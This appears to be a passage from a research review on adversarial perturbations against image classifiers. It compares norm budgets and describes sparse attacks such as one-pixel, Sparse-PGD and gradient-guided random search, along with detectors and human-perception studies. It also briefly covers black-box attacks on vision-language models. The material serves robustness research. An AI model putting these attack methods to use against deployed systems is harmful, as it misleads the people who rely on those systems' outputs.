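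The leaderboard's budgets are still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the same budgets as reference points and add others for L1. Budgets for greyscale images seem to be less settled. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains networks on QMNIST (digits), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing), three datasets in MNIST's format, with a different L∞ budget for each. Its budget for digits is less than a third of the 2017 budget of 0.3.

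The fourth column of the table makes the budgets easier to compare by showing how many brightness steps, out of 255, every value could move if the attacker spread the budget evenly. For ImageNet, the calculation assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

| Image collection | Norm | Budget | Steps per value, if spread evenly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 | Madry and colleagues |
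| QMNIST | L∞ | 24/255 | 24 | *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* |
| KMNIST | L∞ | 16/255 | 16 | *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* |
| FashionMNIST | L∞ | 8/255 | 8 | *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 8 | Croce and colleagues; Scionis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | Croce and colleagues; Scionis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 12 | 1.0 | Scionis and colleagues |
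| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 8 | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 4 | Croce and colleagues; Scionis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Scionis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L1 | 40 | 0.07 | Scionis and colleagues |

CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10, with thumbnails of the same size in 100 categories. L0 is not in the table because, as Scionis and colleagues note, it has no established benchmark.

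The L∞ and L2 budgets for the same image collection allow different amounts of change. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by the full L∞ budget produces an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A model's robust accuracies in L∞ and L2 therefore come from separate tests, and the difference between them can't be attributed to the norms alone.

*SDM* (2026) goes beyond the reference budget, testing CIFAR-10 at L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 24/255. A standard attack succeeded against one defended model in 31.8% of cases at 4/255, 57.3% at 8/255 and 99.6% at 24/255. A budget of 8/255 is convenient for a leaderboard because some attacks succeed and others fail, whereas at 24/255 nearly all models might score close to zero. This reason for using 8/255 concerns how models perform, not whether viewers would still give the image its original label.

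### Why researchers use norms

Norms are quick to compute. A thumbnail requires a few thousand additions, and an attack program can repeat the calculation at every step. Bringing an image back within an L∞ budget is also easy, because the program only has to move each value that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted one. Meeting an L1 budget takes a little more work. Shirian and colleagues' program reduces the size of every change by the same amount, sets those that would fall below zero to zero, and searches for the reduction that just meets the budget.

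Attack programs mostly work by following slopes, so a measure of size is easier to use if it has a slope too. The square of the L2 norm has a slope of 2vᵢ with respect to each change vᵢ. The other norms are less convenient because L1 has a kink wherever a change is zero, L∞ responds only to the largest change, and L0 stays flat until a value starts to change and then jumps by one. Programs that search for sparse changes have to work around these problems.

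A shared norm and budget also let people compare results across papers and years. In 2017, Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 45.8% accurate against the strongest attack they tried at an L∞ budget of 8/255. By March 2021, the best model on the leaderboard reached 66.56% at the same budget. The comparison is not exact, since the attacks differed and the later model had extra training data.

Finally, norms make proofs possible. Suppose a linear classifier calls an image a cat if its score is above zero and a dog otherwise. With the weights and budget of the earlier thumbnail example, an attacker can lower the score by at most about 3. If a picture scores 4, no permitted change can turn the answer into "dog", and we can know this without running an attack. Proofs for deep networks are harder, but they too depend on an exact description of the permitted changes. A proof can't start from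 "every image that people would still call a cat" until someone defines that set mathematically.

Croce and colleagues explain that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable. Attacks give an upper limit and proofs give a lower one, which is often far too low unless the model was trained with certification in mind.

### The charge of habit

None of these advantages is evidence that an image looks the same or shows the same thing after a change with a small norm. Critics say that researchers adopted norms without looking for such evidence. In a survey by Sen and colleagues, half of the papers that used pixel norms did so because earlier papers had. Duhme and colleagues complain that people choose p = 1, 2 or ∞ by default, and often choose ε arbitrarily, then justify it by looking at a few altered images.

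Carlini and Wagner measure changes with the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. They rely on earlier work suggesting that Lp norms approximate human perception reasonably well, but they also write that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and decline to judge which one is best. They chose these three because most existing work had used one of them, and because the defence they wanted to break was claimed to be secure under two of them. That is a sound reason when testing someone else's claim, but it becomes weaker each time a later paper cites the choice as established practice.

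Duhme and colleagues tried values of p between 1 and 2 on nine networks and four image collections. They measured how sparse the resulting changes were and how smooth they were, meaning how gradually they varied from one pixel to the next. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance of sparsity and smoothness, better than the usual choices of 1 and 2. To compare norms fairly, they set ε separately for each model, image collection and norm, so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its normal level. This makes the budgets equally harmful to the model, but again does not measure how the changes look to viewers.

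Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient, and point to research on other permitted changes, such as slight rotations and shifts in colour. Their position seems reasonable as long as the budgets are small. If a cat still looks like a cat after a change of 8/255, a classifier that labels it a dog has a fault. The same defence does not apply to a budget large enough to put the correct label in doubt.

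A budget chosen by habit can be harmless when everyone uses the same one only to compare models, but the result still depends on the budget. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, ε, for 20 defended CIFAR-10 models, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

### Spending a budget or finding the smallest change

Attacks use norms in two ways. A fixed-budget attack treats the norm as a limit and tries to make the model's error as large as possible:

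maximise loss(x + v, y) subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong answer:

minimise ‖v‖ₚ subject to F(x + v) ≠ y

As before, x is the original image, y is its correct label, and F is the classifier. In both cases, the altered values must stay between 0 and 1.

The one-step method and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. The search by Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-norm attack, although it aimed for a particular wrong label. They repeated the search with different weights on the perturbation's size until they found the weight that gave the smallest successful change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) combines the two ideas. Its attack searches for a confidently misclassified image within a budget, and adjusts the budget as it goes to get as close as possible to the point where the model's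 answer changes.

Researchers usually score a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at ε, and a minimum-norm attack by the mean or median size of the changes it finds. Cinà and colleagues point out that these two scores are not directly comparable. Minimum-norm results contain more information, because one set of sizes gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each new ε. Suppose the smallest successful L∞ changes for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, with a median of 0.03. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, three of the five attacks succeed, so robust accuracy is 40%. At 0.06 it is 20%, and at 0.1 it is zero.

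Scionis and colleagues use the resulting curve to rank models without choosing an arbitrary budget ε. They compare the area under each model's curve with the area for an imaginary model that is as hard to fool on each image as the best model in their collection for that image. The ranking still depends on the norm and on which models are in the collection.

The smallest change reported also depends on the quality of the attack. The program may fail to find the true minimum, so the reported figure is only an upper limit on it. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found programming errors in some implementations.

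A minimum-norm attack stops close to the point where the model's answer changes, so it alters the image about as little as it can. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. A fixed-budget attack usually uses most of its budget, because a larger change makes the model more confident in its wrong answer. It may therefore alter the image much more than is necessary to fool the model. If people notice the change or interpret the image differently, a smaller perturbation might have fooled the model without either effect.

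## Changes to a few pixels and changes to all of them

An L0 budget limits how many pixels an attacker may change, but not how much each one may change. A chosen pixel can take any colour, even going from black to white, so the result is usually a sparse perturbation, with a few pixels strongly altered and the rest untouched. The panda's perturbation was dense, since it changed most of the values in the picture by a tiny amount each.

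Changing a few pixels keeps an image closer to its original than changing all of them, if closeness is measured by the number of identical pixels. This is much less clear if closeness depends on what people notice or what the image shows.

### Why sparse changes are harder to find

An attacker who may change k pixels has to solve

minimise m(x + v) subject to v changing at most k pixels

where x is the original image and v the perturbation. The margin m is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so the attack succeeds once m falls below zero.

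An attacker with an L∞ budget can change every pixel at once, but one with an L0 budget must choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours. A CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 of them, and each choice leaves 60 colour values to set.

When the limit is on the number of altered pixels, a perturbation halfway between two permitted ones may not be permitted. If the limit is 20 pixels and two perturbations each alter 20, but not the same ones, the perturbation halfway between them can alter up to 40. A search program therefore can't move gradually from one set of pixels to another. With L1, L2 or L∞, a perturbation halfway between two permitted ones is always permitted.

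A third difficulty is that the gradient gives the effect of only a very small change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that when a whole pixel changes, the gradient's prediction of the new margin can be wrong by up to λC/2. C is the number of colour channels, normally three, and λ limits how quickly the gradient can vary as the pixel's colour changes. If λ is large, the error can be bigger than the predicted gain. A dense attacker mostly avoids this problem by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

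The same paper measures how inaccurate the predictions are in practice. After nearly a thousand steps of a search, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding one pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On five ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which makes the predictions useless. On two of those, the most promising 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The gradient was least reliable for the pixels where it was largest.

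### Saliency maps and the one-pixel attack

Papernot and colleagues published an early sparse attack in 2016. Their program calculates how much each input value affects the network's output for every label. It uses this to build a saliency map, which gives high scores to values that can be changed to raise the output for the attacker's target label and lower it for the others. The program changes the highest-scoring values, recalculates the map and repeats until the network gives the target label or the limit on changes is reached. This makes the choice of pixels manageable, but a pixel chosen early may turn out to be a poor choice once others have changed.

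Su, Vargas and Sakurai took sparsity to its limit in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by changing a single pixel. They chose the pixel and its new colour by evolutionary search, without using the gradient. Each candidate was a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search combined existing candidates into new ones and kept whichever did better against the network. Changing one pixel was enough to give about 68% of the CIFAR-10 test images at least one wrong label, but only about 16% of the ImageNet images. The difference isn't surprising, since one pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 thumbnail but only 1/50,176 of a 224-by-224 photograph.

 

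### Projection and smooth substitutes

Another approach is to make the result of a dense attack sparse. PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step that may alter every pixel, then keeps the k largest pixel changes and restores the other pixels. The weakness is that a pixel that is important in a dense change may not be important once most of the other changes are gone.

One can also replace the count of changed values with a smooth formula that has a usable slope. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, build on this one:

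S(v) = Σ (1 − exp(−vᵢ² / 2σ²))

An unchanged value adds nothing to the sum, and a value that changes by much more than σ adds almost 1. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.5 adds 0.99999 and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.005. With σ = 0.001, both add 1, as they would in a true count. The program starts with a large σ, which makes the formula easy to minimise, and then reduces σ in stages. At the end it rounds the perturbation to whole brightness steps, so changes too small to store become zero.

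To count pixels instead of colour values, Heshmati and colleagues add up the squares of the changes to a pixel's three colour values before applying the exponential. The resulting attacks altered fewer pixels but more colour values than their attacks on single values. They also group neighbouring pixels into overlapping blocks, which concentrates the changes in connected regions.

### Sparse-PGD and random search

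*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls Sparse-PGD the strongest gradient-based attack for a fixed number of pixels. Sparse-PGD gives every pixel an adjustable score and uses the scores to choose which pixels to change. It alternates between improving the scores and improving the colours, and picks a new set of pixels when progress stalls. It keeps the result of every step, even if the step made the attack worse.

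Sparse-RS instead swaps some of the chosen pixels for random ones, gives the new pixels random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if the attack improves. The paper illustrates the value of this rule with a simplified thumbnail in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attacker must include ten of them among 20 chosen pixels. If the gradient gives no information, a program that accepts every step succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

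Researchers usually run two versions of Sparse-PGD together with Sparse-RS and count an image as fooled if any of the three succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines their strengths in a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Each step goes as follows:

1. The program uses the gradient to draw up a list of promising pixels to add, and picks from it with a good deal of randomness.
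2. It picks pixels to drop in the same way but follows the ranking more closely, because the gradient is better at identifying pixels that contribute little.
3. It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient suggest.
4. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. Otherwise it tries other pixels.

The table gives the percentage of test images that a model still classified correctly after 10,000 steps, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD it shows the better of the two versions.

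| Model | Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | All three together | GRS | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse changes (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.1 |
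| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ changes (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 55.1 |

Changing five pixels, half a percent of a thumbnail, is enough to cut an ordinary network's accuracy to about 6%. Training against dense changes doesn't help much when the attacker can alter 20 pixels. Training against sparse changes helps a lot, but it's easy to overestimate the benefit. The model in the fourth row, for example, was trained against Sparse-PGD, and a test with Sparse-PGD alone would put its accuracy at 80.5%, more than 22 points above its accuracy under GRS.

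In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was stronger than the three-attack combination or within one point of it, using less than half the maximum computation. Keeping only the steps that improved the attack mattered most. When the program accepted every step instead, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

### Sparsity under other norms

An attacker can also get sparse changes from an L1 budget, or from a norm with p a little above 1. Duhme and colleagues examined this range in steps of 0.05. Instead of counting changed values, they used two measures of inequality. One is the Gini index, familiar from studies of income. The other, the Hoyer measure, compares the L1 and L2 norms of a perturbation with N values:

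(√N − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure is 0 when every value changes by the same amount and 1 when only one value changes. Turning one black pixel of a thumbnail white changes three values and gives 0.987. If one value moves across the full range and all the others move by a single brightness step, L0 is 3,072, as it is for any change to every value, but the Hoyer measure is 0.78.

Smoothness was measured in three ways. The first measured how much each perturbation changed when blurred by varying amounts, since blurring does little to a pattern that is already smooth. The second filtered out fine detail, and the third tested how well neighbouring pixels predicted each pixel.

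Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p increased, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, although it peaked near 1.3 rather than at 1, as most people would expect. The best compromise between the two was a p of around 1.3 for convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, and typically 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, which relate patches across the whole image.

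The peak may be due more to the attack software than to the norm. Duhme and colleagues used one attack program at p = 1 and another for every higher value, and they say this switch is the main reason for the peak. Their descriptions of the two programs conflict, but by their counts, the program used at p = 1 changed more pixels on most models.

After adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 had to alter almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that such training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. But part of the effect could come from their giving attacks a larger L1 budget when a network is harder to fool. Once some values reach black or white, the attack has to spread the rest of that budget over more values.

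Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks need large changes to individual values. As the previous section described, capping the change to each value left most attacks on ordinary networks nearly as successful. To measure how the caps affected the perturbations, they calculated an effective number of changed values, ‖v‖₁²/‖v‖₂². This number is 3 for the single white pixel and 3,072 for an equal change to every value of a thumbnail. With the caps, the median effective number nearly tripled.

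The capped attacks might simply have used less of their budget, so Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack with the same total change for each image. On ImageNet, the capped attack spread that change more widely. The median largest change was 0.457 without a cap and 0.016 with one, while the effective number of changed values rose from 215 to 1,770.

The program has to apply the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues let one attack finish and then trimmed its largest changes to 16/255, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on only 3.8% of images. When the program applied the same cap during the search, the attack succeeded on about 92%.

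Results for defended networks were mixed. Against two networks trained to resist L∞ changes, one attack's success fell by more than 5% even with a loose cap of 64/255. For ordinary networks, at least, an L1 budget does not determine whether a perturbation will be sparse or dense, and the attacker can often choose either.

### Sparse and dense changes in the four senses

An altered image is no longer identical to the original, whether the change is sparse or dense. A sparse change leaves most individual pixels the same (99.5% of them if five change in a thumbnail), while a dense change may leave none. This difference matters to someone who has both files and wants to find the alteration, since a program can immediately list the five changed pixels. But the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to how different the two images look.

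Whether people can tell the images apart depends on how much the pixels change and what surrounds them. Heshmati and colleagues remark that attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels are often perceptible. A white dot is easy to see on a dark wall but might disappear among leaves. A change of one brightness step to every pixel is probably invisible in most photographs. Finding people's actual thresholds for scattered and clustered changes requires experiments.

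An attacker can make sparse changes less visible by limiting the size of each one, though this usually means changing more pixels. Image size also affects visibility. Viewers normally enlarge CIFAR-10 thumbnails to see them properly, which turns each altered pixel into a noticeable square.

Changing a few pixels usually doesn't change the subject of an image. If five coloured dots are added to a photograph of a particular panda, it is still a photograph of that panda. But viewers sometimes identify a subject by a very small detail, such as the number on a distant footballer's shirt or a birthmark that distinguishes one twin from the other, and changing a few pixels can remove that detail. If the birthmark is removed, the photograph still shows the same twin on a causal account of depiction, but it may not on a recognition account. A faint change to every pixel would be unlikely to hide a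 clear birthmark.

### Where the altered pixels are

For categories, the position of the altered pixels can matter more than their number. Three invented cases make this clear.

In one sparse attack, the attacker puts a bright dot in the sky behind an airplane. People notice the dot but still see the same airplane, so a classifier that now labels the image "ship" has made a mistake. This case best supports the idea that sparse attacks preserve what an image shows.

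In another example, the attacker adds a short row of white pixels to a handwritten 3, closing its open side so that it looks like an 8. Most of the original ink is still there, but the label has changed. Someone who had never seen the original might not suspect an alteration, because the new pixels look like part of the pen stroke. In experiments described later, changing about 25 pixels could be enough to give a digit a new label.

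Changing every pixel would do less harm here for the same L2 size. Turning 20 pixels from black to white gives an L2 norm of 4.47. A change with that norm, spread evenly over all 784 pixels, would shift each one by about 41 brightness steps. The digit would look dirty, but no pixel would go from black to white, so the attacker couldn't draw a convincing new stroke.

Suppose a photograph shows a distant bird that covers a dozen pixels of grey sky. If an attacker paints those pixels the colour of the sky, the picture no longer shows a bird. An L∞ budget of 8/255 would prevent this if the bird was 40 brightness steps darker than the sky, because the attacker could lighten the bird by at most eight steps and darken the sky by at most eight, leaving a difference of 24.

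Moving the same changes to other pixels doesn't affect any Lp norm. Ignoring position is fairly safe with a small L∞ budget, because no part of the image can change much. But an L0 budget limits only how many pixels change, so an attacker can completely change the few pixels on which the label depends.

Real attacks may not choose those pixels, because attack programs look for pixels that affect the network, which need not be the ones that matter to people. But Duhme and colleagues saw one L1 attack on ordinary networks concentrate its changes on the main object. Heshmati and colleagues attacked defended networks by changing connected groups of pixels. These changes could replace important parts of the original object with features of the target category, in which case the image may have begun to show something else.

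The claim that sparse attacks preserve identity better is true of the pixels they leave untouched, and often true of the whole image when the object is large and few pixels are altered. It fails for thin strokes and small objects, where a low count of altered pixels does not guarantee that the label still applies.

### Detecting attacked images by machine

The observer can also be a statistical detector. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and does not need the originals of the suspect images.

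The detector works on features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final scores. It measures how widely the features are spread across the batch. It also adds random noise to each image several times and records how the features respond, because attacked images tend to be less stable. To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, it shuffles the two sets together and splits them again at random many times. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than the differences in 95% of these random splits, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

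On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on batches of 50 images that had fooled the network. It caught essentially every batch from Sparse-PGD, with limits of 10 to 100 changed pixels per image, and did almost as well against L1 attacks.

The same detector also caught at least 98.7% of batches with dense L∞ changes of 4/255, so the result does not show that sparse attacks are unusually easy to detect. At 1/255, it caught between 22% and 81% of batches, depending on the attack. A dense change of 1/255 has an L2 norm of about 0.22 on a thumbnail, while a change to ten pixels can have an L2 norm of up to 5.5. The sparse attacks may have been easier to catch because their changes were larger in L2 norm.

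A detection rate for batches does not apply to single images. When 80% of the images in a batch were clean and the rest had dense changes of 4/255, the detector flagged the batch only 35% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector can also design images to avoid it. Against dense attacks of this kind, the detector caught 82% of batches of ten images and all batches of 30 or more.

Whether two images are indistinguishable always depends on the observer. People might be unable to tell any image in a batch from its original, while a program with access to a network's features can detect that the batch clearly differs from a reference set. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless differences can also cause the program to flag a batch. Even a correct flag does not establish what the images show, so their labels must be determined another way.

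## When people notice the change

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change an observer detects. To measure it for a photograph, a researcher can strengthen an alteration step by step until the observer reports that something looks different. Some people notice sooner than others, and the same person may miss a change she caught a minute earlier, so researchers often report a median.

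The size at which people notice an alteration varies even within a single photograph. It depends on where the alteration is, which colours it affects and what the picture shows around it. Viewing conditions matter too. Fine noise that is visible close up can average out from across a room, where neighbouring pixels blur together, and people are more likely to find a flaw the longer they look. Some researchers therefore fix the screen and the viewing time. In the user study in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants sat in one room at a 27-inch monitor, saw each image for two seconds and then had ten seconds to rate its artifacts from 1 to 5.

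### Comparing, suspecting and naming

What viewers notice also depends on their task. In a comparison, they look for a difference between the altered image and the original. In a suspicion test, they see a single image and say whether someone has altered it. In a naming task, they say what the image shows.

These tasks test different claims. The argument from imperceptibility rests on the premise that people cannot tell the altered image from the original, and testing that requires showing them both. A moderator who checks uploaded pictures for tampering has no originals, so a suspicion test better matches that work. Neither task establishes whether the alteration changed the correct label. A viewer may find an image obviously noisy and still see a cat in it, or find nothing odd about a handwritten 3 that someone has turned into an 8.

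Comparison is the hardest test for an attacker to pass, because viewers who can't find a difference with both images available can't find it with only one. An image that passes a suspicion test, in which viewers see only the altered image, might still fail a comparison.

In a naming task, a viewer who has to choose among ten labels will be right 10% of the time by guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button, which helps to separate recognition from luck when an image is badly degraded. Each participant also sees each picture at only one level of alteration, so nobody can recognise a degraded version because they have just seen a less degraded one.

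### One hypothesis about every norm

Sen and colleagues tested whether any Lp norm matches what people notice. Their hypothesis was that the typical viewer notices an alteration if its Lp norm reaches a threshold and misses it otherwise. The threshold could vary between photographs, but p had to be the same for all of them.

If this is right, all just-noticeable alterations of the same photograph have the same Lp norm. Researchers can test this directly for any p by altering a photograph in two different ways, strengthening each alteration until people notice it, and comparing the norms.

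There are too many values of p to test each one this way, so Sen and colleagues also used alterations for which the value of p doesn't matter. Each alteration changes s of the image's values by the same number of brightness steps, a, which is the alteration's strength.

 

Values below 128 go up and the others go down, so all of them stay between 0 and 255 at strengths up to 128. The Lp norm of such a change is a · s^(1/p), where a is the strength and s is the number of altered values, so two alterations with the same s have equal norms only if their strengths are equal. If people notice one at a strength of 37 and the other at 62, the norms at those strengths differ for every p above zero, which contradicts the hypothesis.

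L0 needs a separate argument because it doesn't measure the strength of a change. If L0 alone determined whether people notice a change, a change to 288 values would be noticeable either at every strength or at none.

### Three photographs and ten kinds of change

Sen and colleagues used 299 by 299 pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier papers on adversarial images. They altered each photograph in ten ways. Eight were the equal-step alterations just described, which changed 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values, in red only or in all three colours. The altered pixels formed a central box, were scattered at random or covered the animal's eyes. For the other two, they attacked a network called Inception V3 with the one-step gradient method and PGD, and scaled the perturbations up or down.

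Participants started from the original and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the alteration by one step, or the left arrow key to weaken it. They submitted the image when it first looked different. Nobody told them what kind of alteration to expect or how strong it was. If they still saw no difference at a strength of 128 in an equal-step trial, they could give up, and many did when only one red value changed.

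Sen and colleagues recruited 68 experienced workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each completed 30 real trials and four attention checks, which took 33 minutes on average. In an attention check, a new photograph stayed the same up to step 19 and became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who stopped before step 18 or after step 22 on any check, which left 42 people.

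### What the participants noticed

The table shows the median results for five alterations of the panda, in brightness steps. The strengths and the L1 norm for the gradient attack come from Sen and colleagues, and the other norms are calculated from them. The attack's L1 norm is equivalent to about four steps per value.

| Alteration of the panda | Values changed | Strength when noticed | L1 | L2 | L3 |
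|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| Central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| One-step gradient attack | nearly all | about 4 | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 |
| Whole picture, equal steps | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |

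L1 is a very poor guide to when people notice a change. They noticed the scattered dots when the total change was 8,928, but the gradient attack only at 1,068,581, about 120 times as much. The results for the other photographs rule out L2 and L∞ as well. On the macaw, the median L2 norm at detection was about 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for equal steps across the whole picture. For both shapes tested on the cat, L∞ equals the strength of the change, but people noticed a box of 8 by 12 pixels at a strength of 35 and the much larger square at 12.

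The test that covers every p also uses the cat. The median participant noticed changes to 288 red values around its eyes at a strength of 37, but noticed the same number of changes at random positions only at 62, presumably because viewers look at the eyes first. The first two rows of the table show that colour matters too. Both alterations change 288 values, but people noticed the dots in all three colours at little more than half the strength.

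In the panda picture, people noticed the change to the central square at 6 but the change to the whole picture only at 9.5. This result is odder because extending the same change from the square to the rest of the picture must increase the norm for any finite p above zero. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

All of these differences are too large to put down to chance. The weakest is for colour, and a difference that large would turn up about twice in 10,000 experiments if colour had no effect.

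### The best of a poor set

A norm could still be a useful approximation. To find the best one, Sen and colleagues took all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph and calculated how much their distances from the original varied under each measure. An ideal measure would give every version the same distance. They divided each distance by the photograph's own distance from a black image to put the measures on a common scale. The distances varied least at p = 3, which also did better than the alternatives to Lp norms they tried.

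The table shows roughly why. The largest L1 entry is 285 times the smallest, while the factor is about 9 for L2 and about 3 for L3. A factor of 3 is still a lot for a quantity that should be constant. And since the cat's two alterations change the same number of values, the ratio of 62 to 37 is the same under every p.

Some of the variation comes from differences between people, which no measure of distance between images could remove, but there is some evidence that people broadly agree on what looks close. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 people a traffic sign or CIFAR-10 thumbnail with up to 20 altered versions and asked them to pick the five closest to it. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice, while the five closest by L1 differed from it by 1.18. The agreement may be less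 impressive than it sounds, because the number of versions varied, and if only six were available, any two people's picks could differ by at most one.

### How far the result reaches

One clear counterexample would refute a claim about all photographs, so three photographs are enough to do that. They are weak evidence for recommending p = 3, though, because another value might work better on landscapes or X-rays.

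The procedure probably made the alterations easier to notice than they would be in practice, because participants could return to the original at any time and watch the picture change as they pressed the keys. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original. But participants decided for themselves what counted as "just noticeable", and a cautious person may have kept going for a few steps after first suspecting a change. They also used their own screens and sat at whatever distance they happened to choose.

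A defender of norms could say that a budget doesn't have to match perception exactly, as long as it is small enough that people miss everything inside it. The usual ImageNet budgets don't clearly meet even this weaker standard in a comparison. The L∞ budget is 4/255, which is about where the median participant noticed the gradient attack on the panda. The L2 budget is 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, people noticed the panda's scattered coloured dots at about 2.1 and the red changes around the cat's eyes at about 2.5, both within the budget. They didn't notice equal steps across the whole panda until about 19, more than six times the budget. (The L2 budget is for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, slightly smaller than these, so the comparison is rough.)

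Sen and colleagues describe the practical consequences of both kinds of error. If a visible change has a small norm, the attacker wastes effort on images that an inspector will reject. If an invisible change has a large norm, the defender may wrongly assume that nobody could get such an image past an inspector.

### How papers justify their norms

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers. Of these, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, and each of those had more than 100 citations. About half of the 27 followed earlier papers in using norms, about 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. By this count, none of the 27 had evidence from viewers to support its choice.

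Some recent papers still don't formally test whether viewers notice the change. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) uses an L∞ budget of 16/255 and confines the changes to a horizontal band covering 22% of the image's height, like the caption on a meme. It describes the result as visually subtle because the changes are small and local, but acknowledges that it includes no formal study with viewers. The panda example gives some reason to doubt that keeping changes local makes them subtle, because there a change confined to one region was easier to notice than the same change applied to the whole image.

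### Judging an image on its own

In more recent user studies, viewers mostly see a single image without the original and judge whether it looks altered. The share of altered images they flag is informative only alongside the share of clean images they flag, called the false-alarm rate, because a viewer who called every image altered would also flag every altered one.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. They showed participants 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". They averaged the results over ten groups of users.

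| L∞ budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the altered images went unflagged at the larger budget, even though participants knew to look for perturbations. But participants were also very reluctant to flag an image. Their false alarm rate was only 2%, so they could have flagged many more images before making many mistakes.

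Signal-detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can correct for such caution. Its simplest form assumes that clean and altered images produce bell-shaped spreads of impressions of equal width, and that the viewer flags everything beyond some point. On those assumptions, viewers who were equally willing to flag a clean image or miss an altered one would have judged about 82% of images correctly at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures are rough because they are calculated from group averages. The larger perturbations seem to have been fairly easy to detect, and the smaller ones much harder but not impossible.

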